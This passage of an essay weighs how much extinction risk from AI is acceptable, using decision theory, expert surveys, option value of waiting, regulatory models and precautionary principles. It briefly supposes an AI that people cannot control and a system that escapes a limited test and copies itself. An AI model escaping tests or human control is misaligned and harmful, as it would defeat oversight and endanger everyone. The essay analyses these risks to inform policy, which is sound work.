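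Beckstead and Thomas (2023) show in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* that refusing such bets, though it seems sensible, has unwelcome consequences. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket for ten years that has a 99.9% chance of working. Each later ticket offers ten times as many years as the last, with 99.9% of its chance of working. Each exchange looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 of them, the person has a ticket for 10⁵⁰'⁰⁰⁰ years with less than 1 chance in 10²¹ of working, and dies that night when it fails.

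Any theory about such choices has to accept one of three unwelcome results:

- **Recklessness:** it recommends giving up any certain good, however large, for a minuscule chance of something sufficiently better.
- **Timidity:** at some point it lets people refuse a slightly lower chance of a prize, no matter how much bigger the prize becomes.
- **Non-transitivity:** it denies that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A must be better than C.

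The proof is that if a theory isn't timid, the devil can always make the next ticket better than the current one. If better-than is also transitive, the last ticket must be better than the first, so the theory is reckless.

In Jones's models, logarithmic utility is reckless and bounded utility is timid. Timidity seems much more sensible for consumption, since a person can use only so much. It is harder to defend for lives, because if the total value of good lives has a ceiling, the value of saving people on Earth could depend on how many happy people live in distant galaxies. Beckstead and Thomas find limits on the badness of suffering even less plausible, since another year of misery doesn't seem to matter less when many have come before it.

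Another response is to ignore probabilities below some threshold. But one can divide almost any outcome into versions that are each unlikely enough to ignore. A 50% risk of extinction over a century averages about 1 in 73,000 a day, so someone who ignored any daily risk below 1 in 10,000 would ignore the entire risk.

*Formal Decision Theory Is an Optional Tool That Breaks* (2024) takes the more relaxed view that people can do without decision theory when it leads to paradox, as they did for most of history. That is reasonable advice for a hypothetical bargain with the devil, but it gives no reason to set the theory aside when the probabilities are large enough that people deal with them in ordinary life.

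### What AI researchers estimate

Researchers give probabilities of this ordinary size for an AI catastrophe. The largest survey, in autumn 2023, had 2,778 participants who had all published at leading AI conferences or journals. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Even the median is 500 trillion times the probability that Pascal gave the mugger. A 5% chance that 8 billion people die means 400 million expected deaths, so the case for taking it seriously doesn't depend on trillions of future lives.

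Pascal's problem is more relevant to small contributions. Shulman and Thornley estimate that spending $400 billion would lower the risk of a global catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If every dollar reduced the risk equally, a $1,000 donation would lower it by 2.5 in a trillion. A donor might fairly wonder whether to act on so small a number. But a government that spends the whole sum doesn't face this problem, and a donor who helps to fund a large programme is in much the same position as a voter in a national election.

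The wording of the question seems to matter less than critics of the earlier surveys feared. AI Impacts, which ran the 2023 survey, notes in its *FAQ* that participants answered four differently worded questions about extinction or similar outcomes. The median answer was 5% for three of the questions and 10% for the other. The typical answer was therefore fairly stable, though it could still be wrong.

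Who answers matters much more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* also describes a newer survey of the audience at a Harvard event on the subject. Before the event, their mean estimate was 50.5%, and the median fell in the 40–60% range. The respondents had chosen to attend a discussion of AI risk, and their version of the question added the word "unimpeded", so the figure is a poor guide to what experts think. On the forecasting site Metaculus, according to Growiec and Prettner, the mean estimate in February 2025 was a 9% chance of human extinction or near-extinction by 2100, with AI accounting for about eight of the nine percentage points. They warn that this may be too optimistic, because nobody would be left to penalise forecasters who wrongly predicted survival.

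The newest survey, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), asked 241 language models from 33 developers the 2023 question. The result is close to human opinion, but it adds little independent evidence because the models learned from human writing.

Individual experts disagree far more than the averages suggest. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from below 0.01%, by the AI researcher Yann LeCun, to 99.9%, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Different definitions can't explain a gap this wide, although some people on such lists are estimating extinction and others any permanent loss of control, often over different periods. Growiec and Prettner cite research that found two camps among AI experts, one that sees AI as a tool that people control and another that sees it as an agent that people might not be able to control.

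### Are the estimates good enough to use?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think governments should give these numbers no weight. In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), they compare the numbers with more reliable estimates. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident by counting past accidents among similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk of an asteroid strike from physics and the craters left by earlier strikes. Estimates of the risk of extinction from AI rest only on personal judgment, because AI has never caused an extinction and no tested theory describes how it would.

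Some forecasters have excellent records on questions about elections or wars, but Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that this skill carries over to very rare events. The usual scoring methods barely penalize exaggerating small risks. If the true chance of an event is 1 in 10,000 and a forecaster says 1%, the error worsens the forecaster's score by about 0.0001 on average, on a scale where the worst possible score is 1. A forecaster could therefore overstate rare dangers a hundredfold for years and still rank among the best.

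They also point to a 2022 forecasting tournament in which participants debated their estimates for several months. The median AI specialist ended with a 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", a person with an outstanding record on shorter-term questions, gave 0.38%. If the estimates reflected the evidence, one would expect months of debate to have brought the two groups closer together.

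Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to choose policies that would be worthwhile across a wide range of risk estimates, including very low ones, but they don't conclude that the risk is zero. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports a different complaint, that speculation about extinction distracts from present harms such as discrimination and the loss of privacy. That is a reason to care about those harms as well, but it isn't evidence about how likely extinction is.

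Defenders of the estimates reasonably reply that a government can't avoid relying on some probability. If it does nothing about a danger because the numbers are too uncertain, it is acting as though the danger were small. Weitzman made this point about climate change, objecting to economists who in effect set small, imprecise probabilities to zero. *The AI Risk Spectrum* likewise accepts that no objective probability is available but still considers expert judgments an important input to policy. Even a low estimate can justify a policy. If the risk were 0.38%, Shulman and Thornley's programme could still break even by cutting it by just under 0.08 percentage points, although that would mean removing about a fifth of the danger instead of a small fraction of it.

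The criticism is a stronger objection to precise risk cut-offs. Jones's cut-off of 7.1% for infinite consumption, for example, is above the median answer in the 2023 survey and well below the mean. A planner would therefore go ahead using the median but refuse using the mean, and the survey doesn't show which is right. Narayanan and Kapoor direct their argument at people who want to restrict AI, but it applies equally to anyone who says the benefits are worth the risk. That claim depends on an upper limit on the probability, which is harder to defend than the claim that the probability isn't negligible.

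### Ruin and repetition

Even a reliable estimate for one decision can mislead if people make the same decision many times. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, a risk writer and former options trader, made this argument with Rupert Read and colleagues in *The Precautionary Principle* (2014). They distinguish ruin, which is permanent, from ordinary losses that people can recover from. Someone who takes many ordinary gambles can expect good and bad results to average out, but ruin ends the series, leaving no later gains to make up for it.

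Taleb's book *Skin in the Game* (2018) illustrates the danger of repeated risks with a casino. If 100 people gamble for one evening and one goes bankrupt, the other 99 can carry on as before. If one person gambles for 100 evenings and goes bankrupt on the 28th, that person cannot gamble on the 29th. Humanity is in the lone gambler's position. With a 1% chance of bankruptcy per evening, the group loses one member on average, but the lone gambler has a 63% chance of ruin over the 100 evenings.

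Häggström applies similar reasoning to AI. He discusses what the computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the "Faust parameter", the highest risk of extinction that a person would accept in exchange for the benefits of AI. Aaronson's own figure is 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because every later model and every rival's model would then be allowed the same risk. If each release has an independent 2% chance of causing extinction, the chance that humanity survives n releases is 0.98ⁿ. This is 50.3% after 34 releases and 49.3% after 35, when extinction becomes more likely than survival. To keep the total risk of 35 releases at 2%, each one would need a risk below about 0.058%, or 1 in 1,700.

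This is a strong objection to judging each release by itself, but expected-value reasoning doesn't require separate judgments. Jones's first model includes accumulated risk, and his planner with logarithmic utility still accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. Taleb and his colleagues would call that a reason to reject expected value. One could as easily blame the utility function, because with a risk-aversion coefficient of 2 the planner accepts only about a 4% chance.

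The figure of 35 releases also depends on the risks being independent and staying the same. Suppose there is a 2% chance that the current way of building AI is fatal, and that if it is, the very first release will kill everyone. Before the first release, each later one would also look 2% risky, but anyone who survived the first would know that the rest were safe. The total risk would stay at 2% however many releases followed. In a less extreme case, suppose there is a 50% chance that every release carries a 4% risk and a 50% chance that none carries any. The average risk of a release is again 2%, but the total risk after 35 releases is 38% and can never exceed 50%.

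Learning can also limit the total risk. If the first release carries a 2% risk and each later one carries half the risk of the one before, the total never reaches 4%. If the risk falls more slowly, to 1% for the second release, 0.67% for the third, 0.5% for the fourth and so on, extinction is eventually certain, but it becomes more likely than not only after about 600 trillion releases. A repeated risk of ruin therefore becomes a certainty only if the risk doesn't fall fast enough, and even then it may take too long to matter.

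There are also reasons to expect a total higher than the simple sum suggests. Newer models are more capable, so the risk could rise with each release. A run of safe releases is also weak evidence that the risk is low. If every release carried a 2% risk, there would still be a 49% chance that 35 releases in a row caused no harm, and that chance would fall below 5% only after 149 releases. If the danger appears only above some level of ability, even a thousand safe releases of weaker models would provide no evidence about it.

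### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

In expected utility theory, which Jones uses, people avoid fair gambles only because extra units of a good thing lose value. The philosopher Lara Buchak thinks that people can also reasonably care about risk itself. In *Risk and Rationality* (2013), she proposed a rule that gives extra weight to the worse outcomes. Beckstead and Thomas describe it as the best-defended alternative to expected utility. For a gamble with two outcomes, where p is the probability of the better one, its value is

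u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)]

The function r describes the person's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the person is cautious, and an even chance of 0 or 100 is worth 25 to them instead of 50. At the extreme of caution, only the worst possible outcome counts, which is the maximin rule.

When extinction is the worst outcome, this kind of caution lowers the risk that people should accept. With r(p) = p², the cut-off in Bostrom's choice between launching now and never launching falls from 97% to 83%, and Jones's cut-off falls from 7.1% to 3.6%. Moderate caution therefore roughly halves a small acceptable risk, but it lowers the acceptable risk by a much smaller proportion when the promised benefit is enormous.

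For the same reason, Buchak's rule doesn't protect against Pascal's mugger. A cautious person would treat a one-in-a-million chance as if it were one in a trillion, so the mugger would only have to promise a million times more. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, the rule avoids recklessness only if utility also has an upper limit.

Giving extra weight to bad outcomes can even count against preventing extinction, as Richard Pettigrew showed in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* (2024). Longtermists think that protecting the far future is among the most important things anyone can do. Pettigrew's argument starts from a view many of them hold, that the value of the future is its total happiness minus its total suffering. On this view, a long future full of misery would be worse than extinction.

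Suppose extinction scores 0, a long happy future scores 100 and a long miserable one scores −100. If humanity survives, there is a 70% chance of the happy future and a 30% chance of the miserable one. The expected value of survival is 40, so ordinary expected value strongly favours preventing extinction. With r(p) = p², survival is worth

−100 + 0.7² × 200 = −2

which is slightly worse than extinction. Pettigrew doesn't recommend acting on this result. He presents it as a difficulty for longtermists who want to allow for reasonable caution about risk, and he leaves open whether they should give up the caution, the way they value the future, or the conclusion that extinction is worth preventing.

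The result depends heavily on the chance of a miserable future. In this example that chance has to be above 29%, compared with 50% under ordinary expected value, and few people who work to prevent extinction would put it that high. If misery could be much more intense than happiness, though, a far smaller chance would be enough. The result also does not hold on a person-affecting view, as long as people now alive can expect lives worth living, because their early deaths are then the outcome to avoid. It is also a poor argument for taking risks with AI, since an AI that people can't control might bring about a long and miserable future.

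## The value of waiting when a step cannot be undone

Most of the calculations so far rely on the evidence people have today, but people can often delay a decision and learn more first. In 1974 Arrow and Fisher, and separately the economist Claude Henry, showed that if a step is irreversible and people will learn more about its effects, taking it now can be worse than waiting, even if its expected benefits exceed its expected harms.

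### A good gamble that is better postponed

Suppose a new technology yields a benefit of 10 in the first period and 90 in the second if it is safe. There is a 5% chance that it is unsafe, in which case deploying it costs 1,000. Deploying now is worth

0.95 × (10 + 90) − 0.05 × 1,000 = 95 − 50 = 45

so it passes the net-benefit test comfortably. Now suppose that by the start of the second period researchers will know for certain whether the technology is safe. A planner who waits for them gives up the first period's benefit and then deploys only a safe technology, which is worth

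0.95 × 90 = 85.5

Waiting is worth nearly twice as much as deploying now, although the risk is still 5% and the planner cares only about expected value. By waiting, the planner gives up an expected benefit of 9.5 and avoids an expected loss of 50. The net-benefit test did not show this because it compared deploying now only with never deploying.

### Where the extra value comes from

Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives a short proof. Let B₁ and B₂ be the net benefits in the two periods, with a 1 in brackets if the project exists in that period and a 0 if it doesn't, and let θ stand for whatever people don't yet know. A planner who holds back at first and then learns θ can expect

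B₁(0) + E[max{B₂(0, θ), B₂(1, θ)}]

A planner who holds back but learns nothing has to choose by averages, and can expect

B₁(0) + max{E[B₂(0, θ)], E[B₂(1, θ)]}

The first amount is never smaller, because choosing the better option in each case can't do worse on average than choosing one option for every case. The difference between the two amounts is the option value. In the example, a planner who waited and learned nothing would deploy in the second period anyway, which is worth 85.5 − 50 = 35.5. The option value is therefore 85.5 − 35.5 = 50. A planner who deploys at once gets none of it, because the information comes too late to use.

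Fisher points out that being able to postpone a decision is valuable only if people learn something in the meantime, and that what they learn is valuable only if they can still act on it. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost–benefit analysis, likewise concludes that delay has no benefit if it can't resolve people's uncertainty. In the example, waiting without learning is worth 35.5, while deploying now is worth 45.

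Irreversibility alone is therefore no reason to refuse a project. *Quasi-Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann 1985) quotes Arrow and Fisher's own warning against reading their result that way, and compares option value to a tax on going ahead. The tax can be modest. *Option Value* (Fisher and Hanemann 1989) works through a partly hypothetical case about a mountain habitat in Mexico where a perennial wild relative of corn grows. In this case, the expected future benefits are $3.1 billion from developing the land and under $0.8 billion from preserving it. The owner should still wait unless developing at once brings an immediate gain of more than $328 million, because research might show that the plant is worth more than the development.

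There is little evidence from real decisions. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica in which option value mattered much less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests are worth to the rest of the world. Option value matters far more in the worked example because the loss that waiting can prevent is 100 times the benefit of the first period.

The proof also applies only to all-or-nothing choices. When people can choose how far to go, the prospect of learning more later doesn't always favour a smaller first step. *Preferences Yielding the "Precautionary Effect"* (De Lara, 2018) reviews four decades of work on this question and describes opposing effects.

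### How good does the warning have to be?

Research rarely gives perfect information. Suppose that if the technology is unsafe, a period of research reveals the danger with probability q, and that it never raises a false alarm. Waiting is then worth

85.5 − 50 × (1 − q) = 35.5 + 50q

This exceeds 45 when q is greater than 0.19, so the research is barely worth waiting for if it would miss the danger four times out of five.

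More generally, let p be the risk that the technology is unsafe, L the loss if it is, and b the benefit lost by waiting. If deploying now has a positive expected value, waiting is better when

q × pL > (1 − p) × b

With the other numbers unchanged, the required value of q depends on the risk as follows:

| Risk that the technology is unsafe | Value of deploying now | Waiting is better if q exceeds |
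|---|---|---|
| 8% | 12 | 0.12 |
| 5% | 45 | 0.19 |
| 2% | 78 | 0.49 |
| 1% | 89 | 0.99 |
| 0.5% | 94.5 | Never |

Waiting for perfect information is worthwhile if the risk is above about 1%. This helps with the probabilities disputed in the previous section, because people who disagree about whether the risk is 2% or 8% can still agree to wait for good evidence. Agreement is harder if the evidence will be poor, or if some of them think the risk is far below 1%.

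Waiting can be the better choice even if the research raises many false alarms. If the research detects every danger, waiting is still better as long as false alarms lead people to abandon fewer than 47% of safe technologies for good. A false alarm rate near that limit would be very bad by the standards of medicine or engineering, but it is tolerable here because the loss from a false alarm is at most 90, compared with 1,000 from a missed danger.

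### When only use can reveal the danger

So far we have assumed that information arrives whether or not anyone uses the technology. Fisher and Hanemann contrast this with cases in which only the project itself can provide the information. A company can't find out how much oil lies off the coast of California without drilling, so the prospect of learning is a reason to drill. But botanists can study the medicinal uses of forest plants without clearing the forest. Even when drilling is the only way to learn, if one exploratory well would provide all the information the company needs, it should drill only one.

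Some AI developers think their products are more like oil than like forest plants. In a 2025 interview, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, accepted that the risks were real but said the only way to deal with them was "to ship product and learn".

Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, models this view. A planner chooses how widely to adopt AI in each of two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the share of the economy that has adopted it. Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 per period and, if AI is harmful, damage of 10 per period, and that the two periods count equally. The planner's choice then depends on whether adoption can teach anything and whether people can reverse it:

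- **No learning:** adopt fully if the risk that AI is harmful is below 10%, and otherwise not at all.
- **Learning by use, reversible:** adopt fully if the risk is below 18%, because one bad period buys the knowledge to avoid another.
- **Learning by use, irreversible:** adopt fully if the risk is below about 5%, adopt partially if it is between 5% and 12%, and otherwise not at all.

When adoption is irreversible, the prospect of learning more makes an optimist more careful and a mild pessimist slightly bolder. Gans adds that laboratory tests can miss effects that depend on how people respond. A test might show that an AI tutor gives good answers, but not how students' motivation changes once every school uses it.

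This is a good argument for gradual release when a small release can do only a little harm. In the worked example, suppose research does not show whether the technology is safe, but a trial at 5% of the eventual scale does. If the trial brings 5% of the first period's benefit and 5% of the possible harm, the plan is worth 83.5, almost as much as waiting for free and perfect information.

Now suppose an unsafe technology would cause the entire loss of 1,000 even in a small trial. The trial is then worth only 36, which is less than the 45 from deploying everywhere at once. It has no value as a warning, because the planner would learn that the technology is unsafe only when the catastrophe happened. If there is no other way to learn, the planner is back to the simple net-benefit test, which favours going ahead.

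The case for waiting before an extinction-level gamble depends on getting warnings without coming close to extinction. These might come from laboratory tests, theory, or failures of weaker systems that resemble the dangerous one. If no such warnings are possible, option value gives no reason to delay, and an opponent of the gamble has to object to the risk itself.

### The costs of delay and the behaviour of rivals

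Delay also causes irreversible losses, most obviously the deaths of people whom the technology would have saved. The OECD notes that in climate policy, both the money spent on cutting emissions and the warming during a delay are hard to reverse, so the prospect of learning more can be a reason either to spend later or to cut emissions sooner. In the worked example, deploying at once is better than waiting for perfect information only if these losses add more than 40.5 to the benefit already lost.

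Rivals can weaken the case for waiting much more. Suppose that while a careful developer waits, there is a probability r that a careless rival deploys a system with a 10% chance of being unsafe. The rival's launch is worth 90 − 100 = −10. Suppose also that the careful developer could have kept the rival out by launching first. Waiting for perfect information is then worth

85.5 × (1 − r) − 10r

which is more than 45 only if r is below about 42%. If the research would reveal a danger only half the time, r has to be below 22%.

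The usual argument for racing is that a careful developer should launch before a less careful rival does. This argument is valid if launching first stops the rival. If the rival would launch anyway, going first adds another risk. Each developer may also think it is the careful one, and then all of them may rush even though they would all prefer an agreement to wait.

With ordinary products, a company that waits can learn from the mistakes of one that doesn't. Drug makers study the side effects of rival drugs, for example. But a company can't learn from a rival's mistake if the rival's AI kills everyone, including the people who waited.

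### Gradual adoption

Several economists have applied these ideas to AI in more detail. In *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, Acemoglu and Lensman (2023) model an economy with many sectors, each of which can switch from an old technology to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If that happens, every sector using it suffers damage, and some can't switch back.

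People become more confident as time passes without a disaster. If μ is the probability that one is coming and λ is the yearly rate at which it would then arrive, μ changes at the rate

−λμ(1 − μ)

A sector should switch once its immediate gain exceeds its expected loss from being stuck with a harmful technology. Sectors with little potential for damage switch first, and the most dangerous ones switch last.

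In the numerical example that Acemoglu and Lensman give, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it takes 20 years on average to arrive. Half of the sectors using the new technology would be unable to switch back, and the yearly damage in each would be one to five times its output. The old technology grows by 2% a year and the discount rate is 4%. Their formula then gives these shares of sectors that should be using the new technology if no disaster has happened:

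| Years since the technology arrived | New technology grows 2.6% a year | New technology grows 3.8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3% | 5% |
| 30 | 29% | 14% |
| 40 | 78% | 30% |
| 50 | 100% | 58% |
| 60 | 100% | 100% |

Surprisingly, after the first two decades or so, the faster-growing technology should spread more slowly. The damage is proportional to the technology's power, so faster growth makes a disaster worse. Faster growth also makes the distant future more valuable compared with the present, so a few years' delay matters less.

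The model works only if growth stays below the discount rate, since otherwise the value of the future is infinite. With a discount rate of 4%, it can't be used for the 10% growth that Jones considers or the 30% in Growiec and Prettner's main case. Someone who expects AI to bring growth that fast can't use the table to decide how long to wait.

Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone uses the technology, and that the economy carries on after a disaster, so the harm is grave but bounded. If a single sector's AI could kill everyone, starting with the safest sectors would bring little protection, because the possible loss would be the same however few sectors had switched. The best plan would then be to wait until the risk was low enough and adopt the technology everywhere. There would be no case for gradual adoption, though waiting could still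 be justified if people do learn about the risk without using the technology.

### Testing before release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, assume that people learn by trying a product on a limited number of users. If m people take part in the test and κ is the number needed to be sure of learning something, the chance of learning is

(m/κ)^α

with α between 0 and 1. If α is one half, a test with 1% of the necessary users already has a 10% chance of success. The first few users therefore bring a lot of information at the cost of little harm, so the model always recommends some testing when a full release would be too risky.

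Developers in this model bear only part of the harm and are also more optimistic about it than the regulator. Taxes don't solve the problem, because a developer who expects no harm doesn't expect to pay for it later. The regulator could charge optimists more in advance, but it can't observe what developers believe, and optimists would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. The best policy is to limit the first release to a test of the right size and then either approve the product or withdraw it. Guerreiro and colleagues see a real example in Project Glasswing, in which the AI company Anthropic released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group in April 2026.

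The main result assumes that a product does no further harm after its withdrawal. Guerreiro and colleagues say that if people can't reverse the release, their policy reduces to allowing products whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms. This is a crude treatment of irreversibility because it gives the second period no weight. Gans's model shows that a small irreversible release can still be useful if the harm also stays small.

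Extinction raises a more serious difficulty. Guerreiro and colleagues allow for catastrophic harms, but they make the harm proportional to the number of users, so a test on 1% of people can cause only 1% of the catastrophic harm. This assumption fits fraud or political polarisation well, but not a system that could escape from a test and copy itself, since that system could do great harm even with few users.

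### A limit on speed

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) models a firm that chooses how far to scale up a technology over time and can never scale it back down. The firm learns both from each increase in scale and from the passage of time. It gains more than society does if the technology is good, or suffers less if it is bad, so it is too willing to take risks. The regulator doesn't know exactly what the firm wants or what it is learning.

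They recommend an adaptive speed limit, a cap on scale in each period that depends on what the regulator has learned so far. The regulator sets the cap at the scale it would choose if it controlled the technology itself, and the firm is free to go more slowly. This policy is "robust" in that it gives society the best worst-case result over all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have.

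A firm that likes risk more than society does will stay below the cap only if it has discovered something worrying or expects to learn something important by waiting. In either case, its caution also helps society. Koh and Sanguanmoo also prove that, among policies that are robust in this way, the speed limit is the only one the regulator would never have reason to change later. For example, a policy that also paid the firm to scale all the way to the cap would discourage it from stopping early, and the regulator would later want to remove the payment.

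This model comes closest to covering extinction. Scale never goes down, so the damage from going too far can be permanent, and nothing in the proof limits how bad it can be. The model can also include safety research that makes a dangerous technology safe while people wait. But the regulator still has to know how likely the technology is to be dangerous and how bad the damage would be, the numbers people dispute most. The policy protects society against ignorance about the firm, but not against a regulator who sets the cap too high. Learning by scaling up helps only if the danger shows at a smaller scale than the one that causes catastrophe.

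Koh and Sanguanmoo discuss the 2023 open letter that called for a pause of at least six months in training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4. With hindsight, they consider it premature, because later systems caused no significant harm and taught people a great deal. The absence of harm is the weaker reason, since a gamble with a 5% chance of disaster also turns out well 19 times out of 20. What people learned from those systems is a fair point in favour of learning by doing.

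### A waiting period for AI that builds AI

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that developers should slow the improvement of AI so that work on preventing harm could keep up. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed a legal waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days after a company trains a much stronger model, before the company uses it to help build the next one. The wait is meant to prevent a runaway loop in which each AI system quickly produces a better one.

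Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version of the rule for itself. According to Parekh's newsletter post *AI* (2026), the company has also delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks.

Amodei's proposal works somewhat like Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit, although it sets a fixed number of days, whereas their cap adjusts to evidence. It partly makes up for this by adding outside testing and a government power to block risky training. As with Bostrom's late pause, the wait comes when there is a powerful system to study. People can also learn without taking the dangerous step, by testing a model before letting it design its successor.

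Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of the dice with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how carefully people build it. This is a fair criticism of the worked example, which keeps the risk at 5% throughout. The case for waiting is stronger if safety work can lower the risk. If work during the first period reduced it from 5% to below about 4.1%, waiting would be better than deploying now even if nobody learned whether the technology was safe.

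The example also suggests that a short wait doesn't have to achieve much to be worthwhile. If the first period lasts a year, a 60-day delay gives up about 1.6 in expected benefits, so it is worthwhile if it has more than a 3% chance of revealing a danger that people would otherwise miss. But the same reasoning doesn't support stopping at 60 or 90 days, because each further month of waiting in that year would be worthwhile if it raised the chance of detection by at least 1.6 percentage points.

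Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, to estimate how long the rule would delay superintelligence. In the model, a 60-day wait delays it by about four months, and Anthropic's 14-day version delays it by 37 days. The effect is small because researchers can keep working with the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had written in September that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and Gould and Bostock conclude that his proposal would not provide that much time.

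The estimate depends on a model of events that have never happened, but the reason behind it is convincing. It is a strong criticism of the rule as a way to gain time for safety research. The criticism matters less if the rule's main purpose is to test each model before it influences the next, because a good test can reveal a danger without delaying superintelligence by a year. Nobody has yet shown how much 60 days of testing would reveal about a system more capable than any before it.

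A national law also leaves foreign rivals free to continue. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project says he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably need an international agreement. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing the lead.

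Amodei, whom Lifland quotes, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build the technology first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. The protection that promise gives depends on the probability q from the worked example, because a company can stop only for a danger it discovers in time.

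## Precautionary principles for catastrophic harm

Anthropic's promise to stop takes effect only once the company recognizes a danger. A precautionary principle is any rule that calls for protective action against a serious threat before anyone has proved the harm. Boyer-Kassem notes in *Is the Precautionary Principle Really Incoherent?* that none of the many such rules has won universal agreement. They differ over what should trigger action, what people should do, and who has to prove what.

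### Weak and strong versions

In the 1970s, German officials based their environmental policy on an early form of the precautionary principle. According to Sunstein's *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, at least 14 international documents contained some version of it by 2003. The best known is in the Rio Declaration, which governments adopted at a United Nations conference in 1992. That version requires much less than an earlier UN charter or a statement that scientists, officials, lawyers and campaigners drew up in 1998 at Wingspread, in Wisconsin.

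| Version | Trigger | Demand | Burden of proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| World Charter for Nature (1982) | Possible harmful effects that people don't fully understand | The activity should not go ahead | In effect, on the activity's supporters |
| Rio Declaration (1992) | A threat of serious or irreversible damage | Uncertainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures | Not stated |
| Wingspread Statement (1998) | Any threat of harm to health or the environment | Take precautionary measures | On the activity's supporters |

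The Rio version only stops a government from using a lack of full scientific certainty as an excuse for delay. The government doesn't have to act on any particular threat, and it can still refuse measures that cost too much. In *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), Sunstein calls such weak versions unobjectionable, since people already buy smoke alarms without proof that their house will burn down. Some critics call them empty. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that regulators have often waited for proof of harm, so a rule against waiting would change their behavior. It would also stop them from relying on cost–benefit analysis when nobody has usable probabilities.

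The burden of proof matters most when the evidence is inconclusive. Suppose the best evidence puts the risk of catastrophe from an AI system at 5%. The developer can go ahead if opponents have to show that a catastrophe is more likely than not, but not if the developer has to show that the risk is below 1%.

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains that supporters of a reversed burden of proof usually want developers to prove safety only up to some threshold. Critics sometimes take the demand to be for certainty, which would stop all progress. The article also reports the legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri's argument that the burden affects what people find out. A company will pay for research if it has to demonstrate safety, but it has a reason not to look if it can sell its product until somebody proves harm. This is a good argument in the case of AI, because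 developers have the best access to their own systems.

Precaution can also affect how experts use evidence. Toxicologists often take a dose that seems acceptable in animal experiments and divide it by 100 to set a limit for people. Until they know more, they act as if people were 100 times more sensitive than the animals, without claiming that this is true. AI developers have no equally simple safety margin, because nobody knows which quantity to divide.

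### Does strong precaution forbid everything?

Sunstein considers a strong version of the precautionary principle that requires regulation whenever there is a possible risk to health, safety or the environment, even if the evidence is speculative and the cost is high. He argues that it forbids every option, including doing nothing.

One of his examples is arsenic in American drinking water. In the worst case, the limit of 50 parts per billion might have caused more than 100 deaths a year, so precaution seems to favour the proposed limit of 10. But the stricter limit would have cost over $200 million a year and might have saved as few as six lives. Spending that much can also cause deaths, because it makes people poorer and poorer people are less healthy. Estimates of this effect, which researchers dispute, ranged from one death per $7 million to one per $50 million. The stricter limit might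 therefore have caused between 4 and 29 deaths a year, so strong precaution would forbid it too.

Precautions against one harm can cause another. A country that bans nuclear power may burn more coal. Long drug trials protect some patients but keep useful medicines from others. Under a ban on advanced AI, people would die of diseases that the technology might have cured.

Sunstein thinks strong precaution seems to give guidance only because people consider just some of the risks. They feel losses more than missed gains, trust nature too much, and focus on dangers that come easily to mind. These habits may well explain some fears about new technology, but they explain the fear of extinction less convincingly, since nobody can remember an example of it.

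Defenders of precaution reply that Sunstein has chosen an unusually broad version. The Rio Declaration covers only serious or irreversible damage, and the dangers of acting and of not acting are rarely equal. If precaution applies only to risks of extinction, much as Taleb and his colleagues reserve it for risks of ruin, most of Sunstein's examples no longer pose a problem for it. Delaying a medicine, for example, may lead to a great many deaths but would not cause extinction.

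### Sunstein's two replacements

Sunstein went on to propose narrower principles of his own, including the Irreversible Harm Precautionary Principle in *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006). It applies when a harm would be irreversible and regulators don't know how large or how likely it is. He argues that they should then pay something to keep the ability to prevent the harm later, because that ability has option value. He also warns that every course of action may risk irreversible harm, and that regulation can cause some of it.

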